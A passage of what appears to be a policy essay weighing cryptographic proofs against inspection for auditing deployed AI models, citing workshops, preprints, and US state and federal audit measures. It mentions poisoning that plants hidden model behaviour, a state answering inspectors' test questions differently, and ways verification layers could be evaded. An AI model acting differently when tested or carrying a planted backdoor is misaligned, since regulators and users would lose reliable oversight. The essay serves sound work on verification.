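The proofs would be a small part of the audit's cost. At Sable's price, proving 3,000 answers would cost about $190. If a loan specialist needs three minutes to judge each answer, grading would take 150 hours, or $15,000 at $100 an hour. A lender that updated its assistant every week would spend about $780,000 a year on grading and $10,000 on proofs. It would also need 156,000 new questions a year.

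The auditor could save labour by asking the old questions again and grading only the answers that had changed, but the lender could have trained the new version on those questions. The lender could also reduce the auditor's work by updating the model less often.

Waiting for the auditor can also do harm when an update fixes a fault. Suppose the lender discovers that its assistant is giving customers false information about missed payments, and has a corrected version ready the same day. A gateway that accepts only certified versions would keep the faulty one in service until the auditor had finished. The regulator could let corrections run uncertified for a few days, as long as the lender logs each one, but a dishonest lender might then describe every update as a correction.

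### Who wants such a chain, and how much of it exists

The research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for the AViD workshop in May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how outside evaluators often have limited insight into how developers build their models, while developers are reluctant to hand over their weights. Evaluators may also need to keep their tests secret, because some contain sensitive or even classified information. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which neither side has to show the other its files.

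Developers might want proofs for themselves, since checking which model is running can reveal tampering by an insider. Some have also said they would rather slow down together than alone. They would then need credible evidence that their competitors had slowed down too.

Workshop participants paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, which the report describes as both achievable with current methods and commercially useful. They also discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used. Neither kind of proof tests behaviour, so if evaluators missed a serious fault, a proof of identity would only confirm to customers that they are using the model that was wrongly assessed. Many of the methods discussed were not yet ready for use at scale.

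Ansari's September 2026 preprint rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. Some of these track or restrict use of a model, for example by counting tokens, identifying customers or limiting where the model runs. Others act on behaviour, by filtering answers or limiting what an agent may do.

The cryptographic mechanisms are mostly further off. Ansari expects attestation of the running model to take two to three years, because the hardware exists but none of the four providers offers attestation through its ordinary service. Ansari expects zero-knowledge proofs of inference and hardware-backed certificates for each answer to take five to ten years. Providers report evaluation results, but none of the four signs them cryptographically, so commercial services lack any link between a commitment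 and a test score.

Ansari's rating for zero-knowledge proofs came out before FlashProve and Sable. It now looks too pessimistic for a company of the lender's size, but it is still reasonable for a provider that would need dozens of extra GPUs for each GPU that serves customers.

The paper also considers whom each mechanism would stop. The lender would count as a "deployer", a party that runs a model for others. Nine of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a dishonest deployer with few resources. Only attestation and signed tool requests are adequate against one with moderate resources, and the rating for attestation assumes that providers will eventually offer it. None of the 20 is adequate against a state, which can run models on its own machines, outside the systems that most of these mechanisms depend on.

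These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five. Ansari also questions one of the paper's own ratings, which treats evaluation reports as adequate for catching someone who has secretly retrained a model. Someone who had done so could skip the evaluation or run it on a different model.

### Agreements between rival states

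Baker and colleagues consider provers that may be governments. Their working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, covers activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months, so the lender's fine-tuning would be far too small to fall within its scope.

They divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. All but the second concern which computation took place and where. Checking a cap on training computation, for example, doesn't require testing what the model says.

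Rules about behaviour fall under the second task. States might agree to release a model widely only after testing how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Inspectors would then have to know which model a state was running and run a good test on it. Baker and colleagues discuss how to run tests securely, but leave the design of good tests and rules to others. They note that verifying that a score is below some limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the original concern.

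Testing only the products that a state offers to the public would miss models that the state uses privately, and a dishonest state might recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them differently.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
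- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. For now, the three technical layers could probably be evaded, because much of the equipment and analysis still needs development. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

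The focus on large-scale computing also limits which rules inspectors can verify. A rule covering 90% of a model's training data is within the scope of the paper, but a rule covering all of it may not be, because a state could break it with very little computation. In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A verification system could therefore confirm the size of a training run and most of its data but still miss the data that changed how the model behaves.

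### Audit laws and pledges

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that the audit requirement begins a year later.

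The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. It might cover the lender's supplier, but not the lender. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. These rules mainly concern the company's conduct. They address a model's behaviour through the risk assessments that the framework must describe.

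The text's audit provisions do not require or mention cryptographic evidence. The lead auditor certifies the results with a signature. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could presumably include proofs or signed logs if the developer had them.

The Illinois text also treats updates differently from a commitment. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. This avoids repeating the work after every trivial change but relies on the developer's judgement, and several small updates could together change a model considerably.

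California enacted two audit laws in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summary of one of them. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the AI audits it covers, and they must be independent of the companies they audit. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law. The summary doesn't mention cryptographic evidence. The other law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

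The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

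It is unclear whether SB 813, the accord or the evaluators' terms give cryptographic evidence any formal standing.

### Inspection or proof

An embedded evaluator might learn more about the lender's assistant in a week than a regulator would from a million proofs. She could read the hidden instructions and ask why they favour the five-year loan. She could look through customer complaints, write new questions about whatever seemed odd, and ask the engineers which faults they already knew about. Unlike a proof, her work wouldn't require the regulator to describe each fault in advance.

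Inspection also directly addresses several gaps in the chain. Someone with access to the lender's servers can see whether the lender runs a second model or another mail server, and can try a twelve-email conversation without waiting for a proof system that handles one. A regulator with the legal power to demand this access would be making a mistake if it accepted proofs instead.

Supporters of proofs reply that many verifiers will never get that access, or wouldn't be believed if they did. A rival state won't let foreign inspectors copy its best model's weights. Baker and colleagues point out that past arms-control agreements depended politically on verification methods that didn't leak dangerous secrets. Even under the Illinois text, a developer may restrict an auditor's note-taking and require her to read documents on its premises. Customers and other governments would have to trust her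 conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

An inspector also sees the assistant only during her visit. If the lender replaces it the next day, her report no longer describes what customers are using. Proofs can continue after the visit, and they don't depend on her honesty. But Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that zero-knowledge audits move trust elsewhere without removing the need for it.

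I think the lender's regulator should start with inspection and use cryptography to keep the inspector's findings tied to the right version. It could require a commitment to everything the inspector tested, random reruns between visits, and a gateway log that an outside party can compare with the email provider's records. At this scale, 3,000 reruns would give much of the benefit of proving every email, and the money saved would be better spent on grading.

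The case for proofs is stronger between rival states because neither side can rely on the other's inspectors or give them free access. But Ansari finds no adequate mechanism for that setting, and the tools that states could use soonest are whistleblowers, interviews and spies.
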